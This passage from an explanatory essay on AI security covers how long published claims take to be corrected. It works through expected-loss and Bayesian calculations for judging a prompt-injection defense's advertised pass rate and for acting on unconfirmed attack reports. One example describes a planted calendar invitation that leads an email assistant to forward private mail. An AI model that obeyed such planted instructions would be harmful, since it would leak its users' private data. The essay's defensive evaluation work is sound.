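A more serious limitation is that a refutation would take months to get through a conference, so it would mainly help people who decide later. The track would also cover only papers from machine learning conferences, leaving out the large security conferences, as well as company reports and most preprints, where many fast claims first appear.

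It is unclear whether any conference has adopted the idea.

### How long corrections have taken

The table shows the delays in three cases from earlier sections, counted from the release of each claim.

| Claim | Released | First detailed public challenge | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench's answer key | 18 February 2026 | 12 days | Task total changed without a note, date unclear |
| 1Password's study of AI patches | 6 August 2026 | 26 to 40 days | 81 days, revision |
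| MIT Sloan's ransomware figure | April 2025 | About six to seven months | About seven months, withdrawal |

How long an error goes unnoticed may depend less on how hard it is to find than on how soon someone qualified to check the claim reads it. The MIT Sloan paper was the easiest to check, but its errors took the longest to catch. Anyone could have found them with the PDF and a calculator, but few people who knew ransomware seem to have read the paper before the trade press covered it in September. EVMbench immediately drew the attention of professional auditors, who had the skills to check it and a commercial reason to do so.

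The table includes only errors that someone has noticed. If it included every wrong claim, the typical delay would be longer, and many claims would have no correction date.

Corrections can be much faster in other fields. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics preprints one day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Readers can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, whereas checking a security defense requires someone to attack it.

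Even 12 days can be too long for a buyer, since 1Password's figure was already in use within five.

### An illustrative decision

Suppose a company expects 10,000 prompt injection attacks a month on an assistant that reads customers' email. The company reads that a defense lets 1% of attacks through, but re-tests of similar defenses found that 95% got through. These numbers are invented, although the 95% resembles several results from October 2025.

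Let q be the probability that the published figure holds for this company. If it holds, 100 attacks succeed each month, and if it doesn't, 9,500 do. The expected number of successes is

100q + 9,500(1 − q)

| q | Expected successes per month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1,040 |
| 0.5 | 4,800 |
| 0.1 | 8,560 |
| 0 | 9,500 |

Suppose a competitor advertises a defense that lets only 0.1% through, with equally thin evidence. At q = 0.5, the expected number of attacks that get through falls from 4,800 to 4,755. The competitor's published score is ten times better but prevents only 45 more attacks, while each percentage point added to q prevents 94. The company should therefore focus on finding out whether the figure is true.

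A short adaptive test can do that. Say the test would break a bad defense 90% of the time, and would wrongly suggest that a good one is broken 5% of the time. Starting from q = 0.5, the probability that the claim holds after the defense passes is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If the defense fails the test, q drops to about 0.05. Even if it passes, the company should expect about 1,000 successful attacks a month, ten times the advertised number, because the test might have missed something.

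The test is worth running only if its result could change what the company does. Suppose the alternative to the defense is to have an employee approve every sensitive action, which would let through 300 attacks a month. If the company installs the defense after a pass and uses employees after a failure, it can expect about 665 successful attacks a month instead of 4,800. Always using employees would keep the number at 300, but the company would have to pay them every month. The test gives it about an even chance of avoiding that cost.

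The 95% may be too pessimistic. Re-testers usually count a scenario as broken if any of several hundred tries works, while the company's 10,000 attacks are single tries. Many real attackers also reuse old tricks that the defense does stop. If the defense is bad but only 5% of the attacks come from people who have adapted to it, the expected number is

10,000 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 570

That is far below 9,500, but still nearly six times the published figure. It could also rise quickly if someone shared a working attack.

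The company should run the test on its complete system, including its existing protections, and write down beforehand what result would make it reject the defense. It should also measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, because some filters, such as PIGuard, also block a lot of legitimate work.

### Acting on an attack report before anyone confirms it

A report of a new *attack* calls for a different response, because waiting may cost more than a false alarm. If the attack is real with probability p, would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs c would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking when

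p × L > c

Suppose researchers report that a planted calendar invitation can make the assistant forward private email. Turning off calendar access for two weeks would cost the company about $2,000 in lost convenience, while a successful attack would cost $100,000. The precaution is worth taking if there is more than a 2% chance that the attack is real and that someone would use it against the company in those two weeks. If the report names the model version, gives the test date and shows complete replies, the chance could easily be higher than that, especially since published attacks usually work again on the same model.

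The same report would not justify an $80,000 redesign unless that probability were above 80%. The company should first try the attack on its own assistant, which may take only an afternoon. It should also set an end date for the precaution when it starts, because otherwise people may leave calendar access off for years because of an attack that never worked.
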